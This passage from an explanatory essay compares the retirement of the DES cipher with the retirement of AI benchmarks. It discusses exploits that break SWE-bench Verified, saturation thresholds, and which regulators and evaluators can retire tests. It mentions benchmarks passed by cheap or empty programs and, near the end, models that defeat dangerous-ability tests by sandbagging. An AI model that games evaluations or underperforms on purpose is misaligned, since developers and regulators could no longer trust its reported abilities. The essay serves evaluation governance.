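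The first and last dates are almost 22 years apart for DES and 21 months apart for SWE-bench Verified. The public demonstration came last in both cases. OpenAI had already stopped using Verified by the time BenchJack broke it.

The earliest dates depend on generous assumptions. NBS held something like an attack test on paper in 1976, and DES passed. BenchJack didn't exist in 2024, and its checklist draws on cheating discovered later. If we exclude the attack tests and count the agreed faults only from OpenAI's published evidence, one span shrinks to about 16 years and the other to about nine months.

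The other settings matter just as much. With DES's five-year term, SWE-bench Verified would not expire until August 2029. With an error limit of 20%, OpenAI's audit would not have triggered its retirement, because the audit established faults in only 16.4% of the tasks. Saturation has no date because it depends on the fifth-best score and the formula. With a record score of 80.9%, Akhtar and colleagues' index reaches 0.7 once the fifth-best model is within about 7.5 points of the record. If the formula used the full number of questions, that model would have to be within about 1.5 points.

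Cryptographers have no error rate to measure, but they could retire a cipher once the calculated cost of an attack falls below a set limit. A limit of $2 million for a machine that finds a key within a day would have triggered the retirement of DES in 1993, when Wiener estimated that a much faster machine would cost about $1.5 million, including development. That was five years before EFF's demonstration, and no one would have had to build the machine.

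### Who could retire an AI evaluation

NIST could withdraw DES as a federal standard, but the power to retire AI evaluations is more scattered.

Benchmark authors know their tests best and can withdraw or repair them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* advises them to plan for deprecation when they create a benchmark and to show a version number wherever its name appears. Akhtar and colleagues also want retirement procedures in the original design. But authors may be slow to withdraw a benchmark because doing so can damage their reputation. AI developers can stop reporting a score, as OpenAI did twice, but one developer's decision doesn't bind the others.

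The European Union has the clearest legal basis for going further. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the law largely leaves providers to decide what this means technically. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, benchmarks will also help determine which models count as having systemic risk, so a gameable test could affect which rules apply to a model.

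San Joaquin's team proposes that the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, keep lists of deprecated benchmarks for safety-critical abilities. The office would update the lists periodically and send immediate notices about critical vulnerabilities. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to correct their published test results by a deadline. The office may not need a list to reject a broken test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and a test that an empty program can pass seems unlikely to meet that requirement.

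In the United States, CAISI mainly gives advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of a voluntary guide in January 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST has more control over tests it runs itself. In July 2026 it launched the AITE programme, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes as testing models on data that developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST can retire one of these tests by replacing the data, without having to persuade anyone else.

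A presidential order of June 2026 gave national security agencies a role as well, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't use the reviews to approve or block a launch. The order also creates classified benchmarks (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the testing framework it completed in August. Because outsiders can't publicly break a test they can't see, the agencies would have to rely on expiry dates and attack tests by their own staff to decide when to retire classified benchmarks.

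Independent evaluators can act fastest because they choose which scores to show. When CAIS moved its dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to Pro, it said that models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks, so it was in effect applying a saturation rule. The decision applied only to its own dashboard.

These evaluators now have some official guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 document advises outside testers to check benchmarks for saturation and contamination and, where possible, to inspect the questions by hand. It also recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, which would have caught the null model's constant reply. But its advice on choosing benchmarks doesn't specify a level of saturation or error at which testers should stop using one. It also treats earlier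 published results on a benchmark as a practical advantage, which is reasonable but favours old tests.

The organisations that run indexes and dashboards seem best placed to apply a retirement rule to ordinary coding benchmarks, since they can act within weeks and developers care about the result. The regulator should have the final say on safety tests that help a company comply with the law, because the company has too much to gain from keeping a test its model passes.

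### A date that a break can bring forward

The rules work better together because they detect different faults. Suppose a group releases a coding benchmark in January 2027 after attacking it and fixing the flaws it finds. The group announces that the benchmark will expire in twelve months and starts building a successor the same week. It repeats the attack test whenever a major new model comes out and plans an error audit for the autumn.

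If an outsider publishes an inexpensive program in June that passes nearly every task, the maintainers stop accepting unchecked scores that day and give themselves 30 days to repair the benchmark. If the repair survives a new attack test, the benchmark continues until January. Otherwise, they retire it in July and release the successor early, perhaps with 200 tasks instead of the planned 500. If nobody breaks the benchmark, it still expires in January unless the maintainers show that it distinguishes between the best models, has few faulty tasks and has withstood recent attacks.

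NIST had parts of this arrangement in 1998, with a review due and AES under way, but the new cipher came too late. If NIST had started AES in 1993, when it first warned that it might replace DES, and had still taken five years, AES would have been ready at about the time of the break.

Overlapping benchmarks would also help users compare old and new scores. The maintainers could run five well-known models on both before the changeover. Runs in Kapoor and colleagues' study cost less than $2 on average. At that rate, running five models on 500 tasks would cost under $5,000, although long tasks and newer models could cost much more.

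Safety tests need a different arrangement when no successor is ready. If a test for dangerous abilities expires or somebody breaks it, the developer should keep it only as a possible warning, as with a test that a model can defeat by sandbagging. Its results could then delay a launch but not justify one, which gives the developer a strong incentive to pay for a successor early.
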